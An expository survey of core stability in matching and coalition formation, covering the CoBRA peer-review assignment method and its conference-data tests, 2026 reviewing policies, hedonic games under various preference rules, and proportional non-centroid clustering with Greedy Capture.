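Aziz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the first member of this last group to finish. It works if the repair has replaced only outsiders on her papers. But their rules also allow the repair to replace a member of the group whom she likes, and the published proof overlooks this case. With three reviews per paper, it can go wrong:

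| Author | Ranking, best first | Reviewers after trading | Reviewers after an unlucky repair | Reviewers if 1 to 4 leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 2, 6 | 2, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 5, 7 | 1, 5, 7 | 3, 4, 7 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 4, 2, 5 | 4 | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |

Four more authors get their three favourite reviewers: author 5 gets 3, 2 and 8; author 6 gets 8, 7 and 2; author 7 gets 8, 6 and 1; and author 8 gets 5, 6 and 7. Authors 1, 2, 6 and 7 finish trading together, and CoBRA may count 1 and 2 as the last to finish. After the repair shown, each of the first four authors could leave and exchange one reviewer for a better one.

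The theorem still holds, because extra swaps can always prevent this. Here author 2 can return to author 1's paper in place of 6, who reviews 4's paper instead. Author 1 then has reviewers 2, 3 and 4, the same ones she would get by leaving, so the four no longer block. In general, such swaps can put back every group member whom the repair took off the first finisher's papers. An outsider who reviews one of her papers doesn't have time to review all the other members' papers, so there is always a paper he can move to, though sometimes a third person has to move as well.

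### Why additive preferences do no harm

The proof doesn't depend on how much more Ann likes one reviewer than another. She chooses first from everything the group could offer her, for all her papers, so the group can't give her a better combination than the one she has.

In the four-person market for houses and cars, nobody in the group that blocked the TTC result had such a free choice. Each of the three members had kept a house or car that another member wanted. Whether all three gained by giving these up depended on how much they valued each house and car.

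Authors cannot refuse one another in this way. No author can review her own papers, and the condition mᵢ × kₚ ≤ kₐ ensures that others cannot use up all her reviewing time before her papers have all their reviewers. A departing group must also give each paper the same number of reviewers as before. Otherwise two lesser reviewers could outweigh one good one, as q and r outweighed p in the market with several objects each.

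### What a core assignment can cost

Authors can sometimes gain by lying to CoBRA. Aziz and colleagues give an example with four authors, one paper each and one review per paper. Author 1 ranks the others 2, 3, 4 as reviewers, author 2 ranks them 3, 1, 4, and author 3 ranks them 1, 2, 4. If everyone is honest, the first three each get their favourite reviewer, which leaves author 4 with no one to exchange reviews with. The repair then replaces the reviewer of one of the three, say author 1, with author 4, her last choice. If author 1 had claimed to like 3 best, she and 3 would have reviewed each other, as would 2 and 4, and she would have had her second choice.

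A core assignment can also waste much of the reviewers' expertise. Suppose there are 100 authors, half in field A and half in field B, and each writes one paper and reviews one. Scores measure how well a reviewer suits a paper. Authors in B score 1 on papers from A and 0.002 on papers from B. Authors in A score 0.001 on papers from B and 0 on papers from A. If the two fields review each other's papers, the total is slightly more than 50. But any two authors in B whose reviewers come from A could leave and review each other's papers, which would raise the score on each of their papers from 0.001 to 0.002. So in a core assignment, at most one paper from B has a reviewer from A. At most one author from B then reviews a paper from A, and the total is at most about 1.1.

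Aziz and colleagues prove that the loss can grow in proportion to the number of authors and that finding the core assignment with the highest total score is NP-hard. In an example like this one, the core is hard to see as a fairness requirement, because it protects an almost worthless gain for field B and leaves nearly everyone in field A without a useful review.

### Tests on conference data

Conferences usually compute a similarity score for each pair of reviewer and paper, then look for the assignment with the best scores. Aziz and colleagues compared CoBRA with two such methods. The Toronto Paper Matching System (TPMS), used for many years by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, maximises the total score. PeerReview4All (PR4A), used in 2020 by ICML, another machine-learning conference, maximises the score of the worst-served paper, then that of the second worst, and so on.

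Either aim can give a group a reason to leave. In the example with two fields, maximising the total assigns the reviewers in B to papers from A, but the authors in B would rather review each other. For PR4A, suppose authors 1 and 2 score 1 on each other's papers and 0.9 on those of authors 3 and 4. Authors 3 and 4 score 0.01 on the papers of 1 and 2, and 0 on each other's. To keep every paper above zero, PR4A must have 1 and 2 review the papers of 3 and 4. Authors 1 and 2 then get 0.01 each, although they could get 1 each by leaving and reviewing each other.

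Aziz and colleagues used data from the 2017 and 2018 meetings of CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The model requires one author per paper, so they had to assign authors to the papers. For ICLR, they used declared conflicts of interest to infer authorship and matched 883 of the 911 papers. They had no such information for CVPR, so they gave each paper in turn to the unassigned reviewer with the highest score for it. This matched 1,373 of 2,623 papers for 2017 and 2,840 of 5,062 for 2018.

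Every paper needed three reviews, and every author did at most three. An author's satisfaction was the sum of her three reviewers' scores. Searching for groups that would gain by leaving takes a lot of computing, so each of the 100 runs applied the methods to only 100 papers, drawn at random. Each run was measured by the largest factor by which some group could raise the satisfaction of all its members by leaving. If every member started at zero and could get more by leaving, the factor was unlimited.

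| Conference | Method | Runs with a blocking group | Runs with unlimited gain | Average factor in the other runs | Average size of the largest blocking group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2017 | TPMS | 100% | 89% | 3.13 | 6.6 |
| CVPR 2017 | PR4A | 100% | 51% | 1.70 | 7.5 |
| CVPR 2018 | TPMS | 100% | 0% | 1.27 | 10.5 |
| CVPR 2018 | PR4A | 100% | 0% | 1.14 | 11.5 |
| ICLR 2018 | TPMS | 90% | 0% | 1.05 | 11.3 |
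| ICLR 2018 | PR4A | 100% | 0% | 1.09 | 15.0 |

The standard methods almost always left a blocking group, meaning one that would have gained by leaving, while CoBRA left none in any run. The size of the gain varied widely between conferences. At CVPR 2017, many reviewers had scores of zero for many papers, and whole groups got nothing useful from the conference. At ICLR, the best-placed group could typically promise all its members only 5% or 9% more, too little to justify founding a new conference.

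Aziz and colleagues suggest that groups with 6 to 15% of the authors could correspond to the larger communities at these conferences. The groups could also be accidental clusters, since any four people can form a group when papers need three reviews. The experiment did not check whether a group's members worked on the same subject.

CoBRA's assignments had lower scores overall:

| Conference | Average score, TPMS | Average score, PR4A | Average score, CoBRA | Lowest score, TPMS | Lowest score, PR4A | Lowest score, CoBRA |
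|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2017 | 1.497 | 1.416 | 1.225 | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.000 |
| CVPR 2018 | 0.286 | 0.282 | 0.224 | 0.043 | 0.099 | 0.004 |
| ICLR 2018 | 0.184 | 0.179 | 0.166 | 0.048 | 0.082 | 0.028 |

Compared with TPMS, CoBRA lost 18%, 22% and 10% of the average score. Using all the matched papers instead of samples gave similar losses of 17%, 24% and 12%. The worst-served paper did much worse under CoBRA, scoring zero on the full CVPR 2018 data compared with 0.73 under PR4A. Aziz and colleagues think that because CoBRA builds its assignment one trade at a time, it may get stuck with bad choices that a method considering all papers together can avoid.

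Two features of the design affect how far the results carry over. The invented CVPR authors are often the best reviewers for their own papers, which they aren't allowed to review. The design also limits each author to three reviews. Aziz and colleagues note that real limits are often closer to six and that the methods differ less as the limit rises.

### Conferences in 2026

The model's assumptions fit computer science poorly because most papers there have several authors. With co-authors, the trading stage can leave more than kₚ authors unfinished, and the repair may then produce an assignment outside the core. It is also unclear which papers a departing group could take, since co-authors may disagree about leaving. Aziz and colleagues suggest that the model might suit grant proposals better, since these more often have a single applicant. They do not account for the drawbacks of leaving,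 such as the years a new conference may need to build a reputation.

The model assumes that every author reviews and that nobody submits more papers than her reviewing can cover. Conferences have been moving towards such rules because they are short of reviewers. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main conferences in computational linguistics, reported 17,087 submissions and only 10,636 reviewers in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). At three reviews per paper, each reviewer would have had to review almost five papers.

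ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), which took effect in October, guarantees a review only to submissions that come with a qualified reviewer or chair. The rest enter a lottery for any spare capacity. One person can support at most two submissions and may have to do up to ten reviews in return. This is close to the condition mᵢ × kₚ ≤ kₐ, which two papers that need five reviews each would meet exactly. But the supporter need not be an author, and an author can submit up to 20 papers if enough other people support them. In the model, an author with 20 papers that need three reviews each would have to do 60 reviews herself.

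Other conferences require less. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe a rule that each paper must nominate a qualified reviewer, and that anyone with four or more papers must help run the reviewing. In 2027, ICLR will allow each author at most one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no such author. The people who wrote them would have no reviewing time to trade, so CoBRA could not assign reviewers to their papers, and in the core they would have no claim to any.

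Methods for matching papers with reviewers still start from total scores. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of the largest conferences in artificial intelligence matched 22,495 papers with 24,854 reviewers. The method maximises similarity, with some randomness and several penalties. It encourages reviewers from different regions and discourages putting two past collaborators on the same paper.

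One of the penalties conflicts directly with CoBRA, whose trading stage pairs any two authors who are each other's first choice. AAAI lets reviewers bid for papers, and Cui and colleagues wanted to stop pairs of people from bidding for each other's papers and exchanging favourable reviews. Maximising similarity alone would have produced 950 such pairs in the first phase of reviewing. Their method produced none and kept 97.2% of the best possible total score.

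A ban on mutual reviewing would also break the proof. Ann could have had any member of her group as a reviewer only because nothing stopped her from reviewing that member's paper too. Under a ban, she might have to pass over her favourite because she was already reviewing the favourite's paper. Ordinary conflict rules affect the proof less. Under NeurIPS rules, for example, people have a conflict with anyone they have written a research article with in the last three years. A departing group would have to obey the same rule, so the comparison between Ann's reviewers and the group's still holds. In the repair stage, however, every swap needed might give someone a paper she may not review.

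## People who choose their own groups

People who form study groups, sports clubs or political alliances want one another's company, whereas authors at a conference trade reviews. Economists model such groups as a *hedonic game*, a term that goes back to work by Jacques Drèze and Joseph Greenberg in 1980. An assignment is a *partition*, which puts everyone in exactly one group, and each person cares only about who else is in hers. A group needs nothing but its members, so any set of people can leave their present groups and form a new one. The new group blocks the partition if every member prefers it to her present group.

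With twenty people, each person could be in 524,288 different groups. Here too, an organiser would normally ask each person to rank the others, then use a preference extension to compare groups.

### Three roommates and a room for three

The core is empty for the three roommates when rooms hold two people. Person 1 prefers 2 to 3, person 2 prefers 3 to 1, person 3 prefers 1 to 2, and all of them prefer any company to being alone. In this version, all three may also share one room.

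Under the *best-member* rule, each person judges a group by the companion she likes most. Under the *worst-member* rule, she judges it by the companion she likes least. If two groups tie, she prefers the smaller one. Person 1 then ranks her options as follows, best first:

- best-member: with 2, with both, with 3, alone
- worst-member: with 2, with 3, with both, alone

The other two rank theirs in the same way, one step further round the circle. There are five partitions to check:

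| Partition | Who blocks under best-member | Who blocks under worst-member |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | Nobody | Any pair |
| 1 and 2 together, 3 alone | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 and 3 together, 1 alone | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| 3 and 1 together, 2 alone | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Everyone alone | Any pair, or all three | Any pair, or all three |

Under the best-member rule, person 1 would like to leave the trio and pair up with 2, but 2 would lose her favourite companion. The other two pairs fail for the same reason, so the trio is in the core. Under the worst-member rule, person 1 would gain by pairing up with 2 because she would get away from 3. Person 2's least favourite companion is person 1 in both the trio and the pair, but she prefers the smaller group, so she would gain too. The core is empty under this rule.

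Without the tie rule, person 2 would be indifferent and would not join the blocking pair. The trio would then be in the core, though not in the strict core.

### The best member

In *Stability in One-Sided Matching Markets* (1998), Cechlárová and Romero-Medina proved that the core is never empty under the best-member rule if nobody is indifferent between two people. Their procedure is TTC with people in place of houses, and each cycle becomes a group. Anyone who finds none of the remaining people acceptable points to herself.

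Nobody in the first cycle can gain by joining a blocking group. Suppose Ann is in the cycle and joins one. She already has her favourite companion, so she can gain only from a smaller group that also contains that companion. The companion must gain too, so the group must also contain the companion's favourite, and so on around the cycle. The blocking group therefore contains the whole cycle and cannot be smaller than Ann's current group. The same argument applies to the next cycle, among the people who are left.

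Cechlárová and Romero-Medina illustrate the procedure with ten people:

| Person | Companions she accepts, best first | Her group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 1, 7, 10 |
| 2 | 4, 3, 1, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 5, 9 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 |
| 4 | 1, 9, 2, 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 |
| 5 | 3, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 |
| 6 | 4, 7, 5 | alone |
| 7 | 1, 5, 6 | 1, 7, 10 |
| 8 | 2, 5, 6 | alone |
| 9 | 5, 6, 3, 10, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 |
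| 10 | 7, 5, 9, 1 | 1, 7, 10 |

Person 1 points to 10, 10 to 7, and 7 to 1, so these three leave first. Person 4 had been pointing to 1 and now points to 9, which completes a cycle of five, and those five leave next. Everyone 6 would accept has now left, so she lives alone. Person 8 would accept 6, but 6 would not accept her, so 8 lives alone too.

Person 7 would not accept 10 as her only companion, but she accepts a group with 10 because 1 is also in it. Real people may be less willing to do this, and Cechlárová and Romero-Medina call the rule optimistic. But under this rule, nobody can gain by misreporting her ranking.

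The guarantee no longer holds when preferences include ties. If persons 1 and 3 accept only person 2, who likes both of them equally, the strict core is empty for the same reason as in the housing market where two owners competed for house 2. The core still contains both pairings, but in larger examples with ties it can also be empty. Woeginger (2012), in *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation*, reports a proof by Cechlárová and Hajduková that deciding whether the core is empty is NP-complete when ties are allowed.

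Checking whether any group blocks a given partition is easy, even with ties. For each group size k, an arrow goes from Ann to Bea if Ann would rather be in any group of at most k people that includes Bea than in her present group. Some group of at most k people blocks the partition exactly when the arrows contain a cycle of at most k people.

### The worst member

Under the worst-member rule, we only need to check whether single people and pairs block. If a larger group blocks, any two of its members also block, since leaving out the others can't give either of them a worse companion. With the tie rule, any two members of a group of three or more would rather be a pair. A core partition therefore contains only pairs and single people, and finding one is the roommates problem again. When rankings are strict, an algorithm that Robert Irving published in 1985 quickly finds a core partition or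 shows that none exists.

Its first stage strikes out pairs that can't occur in a core partition. Suppose Bea is Ann's first choice among the people who would accept Ann. Bea can always have Ann, so she will never settle for anyone she ranks below Ann, and we can strike out her pairs with those people. Repeating this in the ten-person example leaves 5, 6 and 7 with nobody but each other. Person 5 prefers 6 to 7, 6 prefers 7 to 5, and 7 prefers 5 to 6. This is the three-roommate example again, so the core is empty.

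Without the tie rule, 5, 6 and 7 can stay together. The core then contains the partition in which 1 lives with 3, 2 with 4, 9 with 10, and 8 alone. Under this version of the rule, groups in the core can have at most three members if rankings are strict. A group of four contains six pairs, and each member has only one least favourite companion, so in at least two pairs neither person is the other's least favourite. Both people in such a pair would gain by leaving together. Larger groups contain more such pairs. Woeginger reports that Cechlárová and Hajduková adapted Irving's algorithm to this version and proved that, if rankings can contain ties, deciding whether the core is empty is NP-complete.

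### Adding up values

With additive values, a person values a group at the sum of the values they give its other members. If no value is negative, everyone is at least as well off in one big group as in any other, so the core is not empty. This is true of the three roommates if one room can hold them all. The core can be empty only if some people would rather avoid others or if group size is limited.

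Woeginger gives an example with five people at a round table. Each values her left-hand neighbour at 2, her right-hand neighbour at 1, and the other two at −4. Any group of three or more includes someone with a negative total, who would rather be alone, so people can only be alone or paired with a neighbour. If two neighbours are both alone, they gain by pairing up. Otherwise there are two pairs and one person alone. That person can approach her right-hand neighbour, who gets 1 from her current partner but would get 2 from her, so they pair up. This leaves someone else alone, who can make the same offer to her own right-hand neighbour, and so on without end.

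Deciding whether an additive game has a core partition is probably much harder than an NP-complete problem. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but checking a proposed core partition is coNP-complete because it means ruling out every possible blocking group. Woeginger proved in 2013 that deciding whether a core partition exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the next class above NP. *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (Peters, 2015) extended this result to the strict core and showed that both questions remain as hard when any two people value each other equally and nobody gives more than ten others a nonzero value. Peters expects that even modern solvers for NP-complete problems would need exponentially many runs to find a core partition.

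Small groups can organise most easily, but checking only them can miss large gains available to bigger groups. *Quantifying Core Stability Relaxations in Hedonic Games* (2024) shows that, with additive values, there are partitions that no group of up to four people blocks, but in which a group of up to 14 could make every member five times as well off.

### Averaging values

When someone Ann likes a little joins her group, the total value she places on its members rises, but the average may fall. *Fractional Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Brandl and colleagues, 2017) began the study of people who judge a group by the average value they place on its members. These include people who want as large a proportion of friends in their group as possible.

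Definitions differ on whether a person includes herself, at a value of zero, when averaging the values she gives to her group's members. *ε-fractional Core Stability in Hedonic Games* (2023) averages over the other members only, while the calculations in *Quantifying Core Stability Relaxations in Hedonic Games* divide by the size of the whole group. This difference can determine whether the core is guaranteed to exist.

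Suppose any two people value each other equally, and each person judges a group by her average value for its other members. That average is never higher than her highest single value. If the highest mutual value is positive, the two people who share it can be paired, and neither can do better in any other group. Pairing the remaining people in the same way, until no two of them have a positive mutual value, gives a grouping in the core. This takes little computation.

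If the average counts the person herself, two friends who value each other at 1 get only ½ each. Three mutual friends get ⅔ each, and four get ¾. This gives people a reason to look for larger groups, and those groups may need the same members. The core can then be empty, even if all values are 0 or 1 and mutual. Peters reports that deciding whether it is empty is Σ₂ᵖ-hard in this case, as it is for additive values.

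If values need not be mutual, the core can be empty under both definitions. The five people at the round table are an example, because dividing by the group's size does not change the sign of a total or how each person ranks her two neighbours.

### Friends and enemies

In *Simple Priorities and Core Stability in Hedonic Games*, Dimitrov, Borm and colleagues (2006) studied people who regard everyone else as a friend or an enemy. Friendship need not be mutual. Under *appreciation of friends*, a person prefers the group with more friends and, if the numbers are equal, the one with fewer enemies. Under *aversion to enemies*, she prefers the group with fewer enemies and, if the numbers are equal, the one with more friends. Both preferences are additive. With n people, a friend counts n and an enemy −1 under appreciation of friends, while a friend counts 1 and an enemy −n under aversion to enemies.

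The core is never empty under either appreciation of friends or aversion to enemies, but the two can produce very different groups. Suppose Ann's only friend is Bea, Bea's is Cat, Cat's is Ann, and Dee's is Ann. Under appreciation of friends, the core contains the partition with Ann, Bea and Cat together and Dee alone. Ann would gain by leaving with only Bea, but Bea would refuse because she would lose Cat. Under aversion to enemies, nobody will stay in a group with an enemy, and no two of these people are mutual friends, so everyone is alone.

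To find a partition under appreciation of friends, draw an arrow from each person to each of her friends, and put two people in the same group if each can reach the other by following arrows. Suppose some people from these groups want to leave together. Among the groups they come from, at least one has no arrows to any of the others, so the people leaving that group have no friends among the rest of those leaving. If part of the group stays behind, someone who leaves has a friend among those who stay, so she ends up with fewer friends than before. If the whole group leaves, its members keep the same friends and gain only enemies. Either way, someone is worse off, so the partition is in the strict core as well as the core. The partition can be found quickly, and no one can benefit by lying about who her friends are.

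Under aversion to enemies, the procedure forms the largest possible group of mutual friends, sets it aside and repeats with the rest. The group's members can't do better, because any larger group would contain an enemy of one of its members. Finding the largest set of mutual friends is NP-hard. Every core partition must contain a set of that size, so finding any core partition is just as hard.

The strict core may be empty under aversion to enemies. Three people are enough, if one is a mutual friend of two people who are enemies. If she pairs with one of them, the other can offer to pair with her instead, which makes that person better off and leaves her no worse off. If people can also be neutral about others, the core itself is no longer guaranteed to be non-empty, and Peters reports that deciding whether it is empty is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

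### The top coalition property

The procedure for mutual friends and the one for pairing people with the highest mutual value both rely on a general condition called the *top coalition property*. A game has this property if every set V of people contains a group S such that each member of S likes S at least as much as any other group she could form with people in V. Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi introduced it in *Core in a simple coalition formation game* (2001) after finding that neither additive values nor preferences that depend only on a group's size guarantee a core.

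The core is not empty if every set of people contains a group that each of its members likes at least as much as any other group she could form within that set. To find a partition in the core, take such a group from the whole population, set it aside, take another from those who remain, and continue until nobody is left. Suppose some group blocks this partition, and consider a member who was set aside first. Everyone in the blocking group was still available then, so she likes her assigned group at least as much. She would not gain by switching, so the group cannot block.

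The property holds if everyone ranks groups on the same scale. For example, if business partners divide their profits equally, everyone wants to be in the group with the highest profit per head.

A weaker version allows the members of S to be arranged in layers. Those in the first layer cannot do better within V, and those in later layers can do better only with the help of somebody from an earlier layer. Suppose Ann most wants to be alone with Bea, and Bea would like Cat to join them. Ann and Bea then form a group of this kind, because the group Bea prefers includes Ann. The only extra step in the proof is to look at the earliest layer as well as the earliest group. Lahiri (2003), in *Stable Outcomes For Contract Choice Problems*, writes out this proof for groups that can also choose between several ways of dividing what they earn.

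Neither version is necessary. Under the best-member rule, person 1 of the three roommates likes person 2 best, person 2 likes person 3 best, and person 3 likes person 1 best. No group satisfies even the weaker condition, yet putting all three together is in the core. Another condition, *top responsiveness*, covers both this case and appreciation of friends. It requires each person to have a single favourite among the groups she could form from any set of people that includes her. She compares two groups first by her favourites within them, and she prefers to leave out people who aren't in her favourite.

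### Preferences that agree about shared groups

The top coalition property has to hold for every subset of the population, which is hard to check. Pycia (2010), in *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation*, looks instead at two people at a time. Preferences are *pairwise aligned* if any two people rank the groups that contain them both in the same way. For all people a and b, and all groups C and D that contain both of them but not the whole population,

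C ≿ₐ D ⇔ D is no better than C for b,

where C ≿ₐ D means that a likes C at least as much as D.

Pycia studies rules for sharing what a group earns. In his example, firms f and g can each hire worker 1, worker 2 or both. A group divides its output either equally or by Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining, in which each member's share is proportional to the benefit she would get from the whole output.

| Group | Output | Equal shares | Kalai–Smorodinsky shares |
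|---|---|---|---|
| f and 1 | 27 | 13.5 each | 13.1 and 13.9 |
| f and 2 | 25 | 12.5 each | 13.9 and 11.1 |
| f, 1 and 2 | 27 | 9.0 each | 9.4, 10.0 and 7.5 |
| g, 1 and 2 | 43 | 14.3 each | 18.6, 13.0 and 11.4 |

Other groups produce almost nothing. With equal shares, g and both workers form a group that none of them wants to leave. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining, worker 1 would leave this group for f and get 13.9 instead of 13.0. Firm f would then drop her for worker 2 and get 13.9 instead of 13.1. Worker 2 would then leave f to re-form the group with g and worker 1, and get 11.4 instead of 11.1, so the core is empty.

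Preferences in this table are pairwise aligned under both rules, so alignment in a single market does not guarantee a core. Pycia's theorem concerns a sharing rule applied to every possible set of outputs. If any three people can form a group and every member's share rises continuously and without limit as output grows, a core partition exists for all outputs exactly when the rule always produces aligned preferences. Equal sharing always does, but Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining can fail to. For example, if firm f and both workers produced 39 instead of 27, the firm would prefer hiring both workers to hiring only worker 1, while worker 1 would prefer to be the only one hired.

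The roommates problem shows why groups of three must be possible. When rooms hold two, any two people can share only one group, so their preferences are always aligned, but the core can still be empty. Alignment is necessary to guarantee a nonempty core only where preferences can vary widely. Under the best-member rule, persons 1 and 2 disagree about whether 3 should join them, but the core is never empty.

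Gallo and Klaus (2024), in *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems*, study people who share a budget too small to meet their claims. They report an earlier theorem by Gallo and Elena Inarra that a core partition always exists if the sharing rule has three properties. First, small changes in the budget or claims never cause large changes in the shares. Second, nobody gets less when the budget grows. Third, the rule is *consistent*, which means that if some members of a group pooled their shares and divided them again by the same rule, each would get the same amount as before.

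Consistency helps because it makes preferences agree. If Ann and Bea could both join either of two groups, the rule divides their joint share in the same way in both. The group that gives the pair more in total therefore gives each of them at least as much as the other group would, so they rank the groups alike, apart from possible ties.

In Gallo and Klaus's example, three researchers claim 2, 6 and 22. A group divides its budget equally, except that nobody gets more than her claim.

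| Group | Budget | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 2 and 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 12 | 2 and 10 |
| 2 and 3 | 14 | 6 and 8 |
| All three | 15 | 2, 6 and 7 |

A researcher on her own gets nothing. The core contains the partition in which all three work together and the one in which 1 and 3 work without 2. Researcher 3 would rather work with 1 alone than with both, but researcher 1 gets a payoff of 2 either way and has no reason to leave. Under the strict core, 1's indifference would be enough for 1 and 3 to leave together. Researcher 2 could draw 1 away from 3 in the same way, so the strict core is empty.

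### Limits on group size

A teacher who divides students into project groups may want them neither too small nor too large. Such limits can leave the core empty even when nobody dislikes anyone. Suppose there are four students and groups must have two or three members. Ann and each of the other three value one another at 1, and the other three value each other at 0. Every valid partition has two pairs. Ann and her partner each get 1, and the other two get 0. Ann can then leave her partner and join the other two, which gives her 2 and each of them 1, so every partition is blocked. If one student could be left on her own, Ann and any two others would form a group that nobody could break up.

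When values are additive and groups have a maximum size, it is computationally hard to decide whether the core or strict core is empty. *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues, 2025) cites this 2024 result by Levinger and co-authors. A weaker version of the strict core allows a group to leave only if this hurts nobody, including those left behind. This version is never empty, and finding a partition in it takes little time.

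Bullinger and colleagues' own results are about one person moving from one existing group to another. In the example with Ann, they show that one of the two students not paired with her would always want to join her pair. The move hurts nobody, but it leaves a group of one, which is too small.

If any two people value each other equally, and people may move only when both groups stay within the limits, some partition is always stable against single moves. Suppose Cat gains 3 by moving. The other people in her old and new groups together also gain 3, because each of them values her as much as she values them. The total value rises by 6, so nobody can gain by an allowed move from a partition with the highest possible total. This argument does not work for the core, which can be empty even when values are mutual.

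If values need not be mutual, moves by one person at a time can go on forever even when the core is not empty. Suppose five people sit in a circle and each values only the next person, at 1. Groups must have two or three members, so every partition is a pair and a trio. Someone in the trio always values a person in the pair, and she can join the pair without hurting either member. But the partition {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} is in the core. Only 3 and 5 could still gain, and neither values the other. Person 4 would let 3 join her but would gain nothing, so she would not help 3 to block.

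Bullinger and colleagues also consider groups with a maximum size but no minimum. In this case, there is always a partition in which nobody can gain by moving without hurting someone in the old group or the new one, and they give a fast algorithm for finding one. If people may move whenever they gain, even if this hurts others, deciding whether a stable partition exists is NP-complete.

### Caring about the other groups

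In a sports league, players care about their own team and also about how talent is spread among their rivals. Their preferences are therefore over whole partitions of the players into teams, and a group that wants to leave has to guess what everyone else will do. Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025), in *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, assume that people whose group loses a member end up alone and that all other groups stay as they are. In their core, as in the strict core, people who are indifferent to leaving can still join a departing group.

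Under the definitions used here, people who leave may form several new groups in the test for the core, but only one in the test for the *stable set*. This makes no difference if people care only about their own group, because each new group could have left by itself, but it can matter a great deal if they also care about the other groups.

In one example, six people form the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. People 3, 4, 5 and 6 would all gain by regrouping as {3, 6} and {4, 5}. Neither new pair would gain by forming alone, because that would leave the other two people on their own. The original partition is therefore in the stable set but not in the core. The stable set contains four partitions, and the core is empty.

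Bonifacio and colleagues found a condition that guarantees the core is not empty. Everyone must agree on which few partitions are best, though they may rank those partitions differently. For any two of these partitions, the first must also contain a group that is not in the second and whose members all prefer the first. The core then consists of exactly these partitions. Such broad agreement about whole partitions is probably rare.

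These results are more useful when people care first about their own group and consider the others only to break ties. The same partitions are then stable as if people ignored the other groups, so conditions such as the top coalition property still guarantee a partition that no single group can upset by leaving. The condition on the best few partitions adds little here, because it holds only if everyone has the same favourite partition.

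## Dividing people into a fixed number of groups

A teacher with 100 students and eight project topics needs eight groups. If any set of students who like one another could form their own group, as in a hedonic game, she might end up with thirty. A fairer rule gives each set of students a claim to the groups in proportion to its size. With n people and k groups, a set may break away only if it has at least n/k members, or 13 here. If every group were that large, there would be at most k groups.

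*Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering* (Caragiannis, Micha and Shah, 2024) applies this entitlement to people who care about who else is in their group. In computer science, clustering means sorting items into groups of similar ones, and "non-centroid" means that no group has a centre or representative. The model also covers organisations that train machine-learning models together and want partners with similar data.

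### Distances and losses

Every two people are some distance apart, and everyone wants companions who are close by. Distances are mutual and obey the triangle inequality, so Ann is never further from Cat than her distance from Bea plus Bea's distance from Cat. A person can judge a group by her *average loss*, which is her average distance from its members, or by her *maximum loss*, which is her distance from the member furthest away. These correspond to the average-value and worst-member preferences in free group formation.

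If any set could leave, the core would be trivial. A person alone has a loss of zero, so anyone grouped with someone at a different location would leave. The entitlement rules this out, but it also means a small set may have to stay with a companion whom all its members dislike.

Since the core may be empty, Caragiannis and colleagues also measure how far a division is from it. For a number α of at least 1, a division is in the *α-core* if no set S of at least n/k people has

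α × (i's loss in S) < (i's present loss) for every member i of S.

In the 2-core, for example, no entitled set can cut every member's loss to less than half. The 1-core is the core itself.

If losses don't come from distances, no value of α guarantees a stable division. Take the three roommates again and add a fourth person whom nobody wants. There are two groups, so any two people may leave to form their own. Each roommate has a loss of 1 with only her first choice, 100 with only her second choice, and 10,000 in any other group. If 1 and 2 share a group, 3 is alone or with the fourth person. Persons 2 and 3 can then leave together, which cuts 2's loss from at least 100 to 1 and 3's from 10,000 to 100. Every other division also lets some pair improve by a factor of at least 100, and larger losses would make this factor as large as we like. This cycle can't occur with distances, because two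 people in a pair always have the same loss.

### Greedy Capture

The *Greedy Capture* algorithm draws a circle around each person and lets all the circles grow at the same speed. As soon as a circle contains n/k people (rounded up) who are not yet in a group, they form one and leave. The other circles continue to grow. When too few people remain to fill a group, they form the last one.

Suppose six people stand on a line and the organiser wants two groups, so three people may break away.

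| Person | Position | Radius at which her circle holds three people | Maximum loss under Greedy Capture | Maximum loss if Cat, Dee and Eve leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Bea | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Cat | 20 | 11 | 20 | 12 |
| Dee | 31 | 11 | 69 | 11 |
| Eve | 32 | 12 | 68 | 12 |
| Fay | 100 | 69 | 69 | 100 |

Bea's circle is the first to hold three people, so Ann, Bea and Cat form one group, and Dee, Eve and Fay form the other. But Cat, Dee and Eve would all gain by leaving together, so the division is not in the core. Cat would gain the least, with her loss falling from 20 to 12, a factor of 5/3, so the division is in the 5/3-core.

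If the three leave, the new division is in the core. Ann and Bea both want to get rid of Fay, but they need a third person to be entitled to form their own group, and none of Cat, Dee and Eve would join them. The core division is not obviously kinder, since it raises the six people's total loss from 256 to 325, and the other three's gains leave Ann and Bea worse off.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that under maximum loss, Greedy Capture always produces a grouping in the 2-core. Suppose Cat is the first member of an entitled set to join a group, captured by a circle of radius r. Everyone in her group is within r of the person at the centre, so by the triangle inequality her loss is at most 2r. The whole entitled set was still available when the circle captured her, so if all its members had been less than r from Cat, her own circle would have captured a group earlier. Somebody in the set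 is therefore at least r away from her, and leaving with the set cannot cut her loss by more than half.

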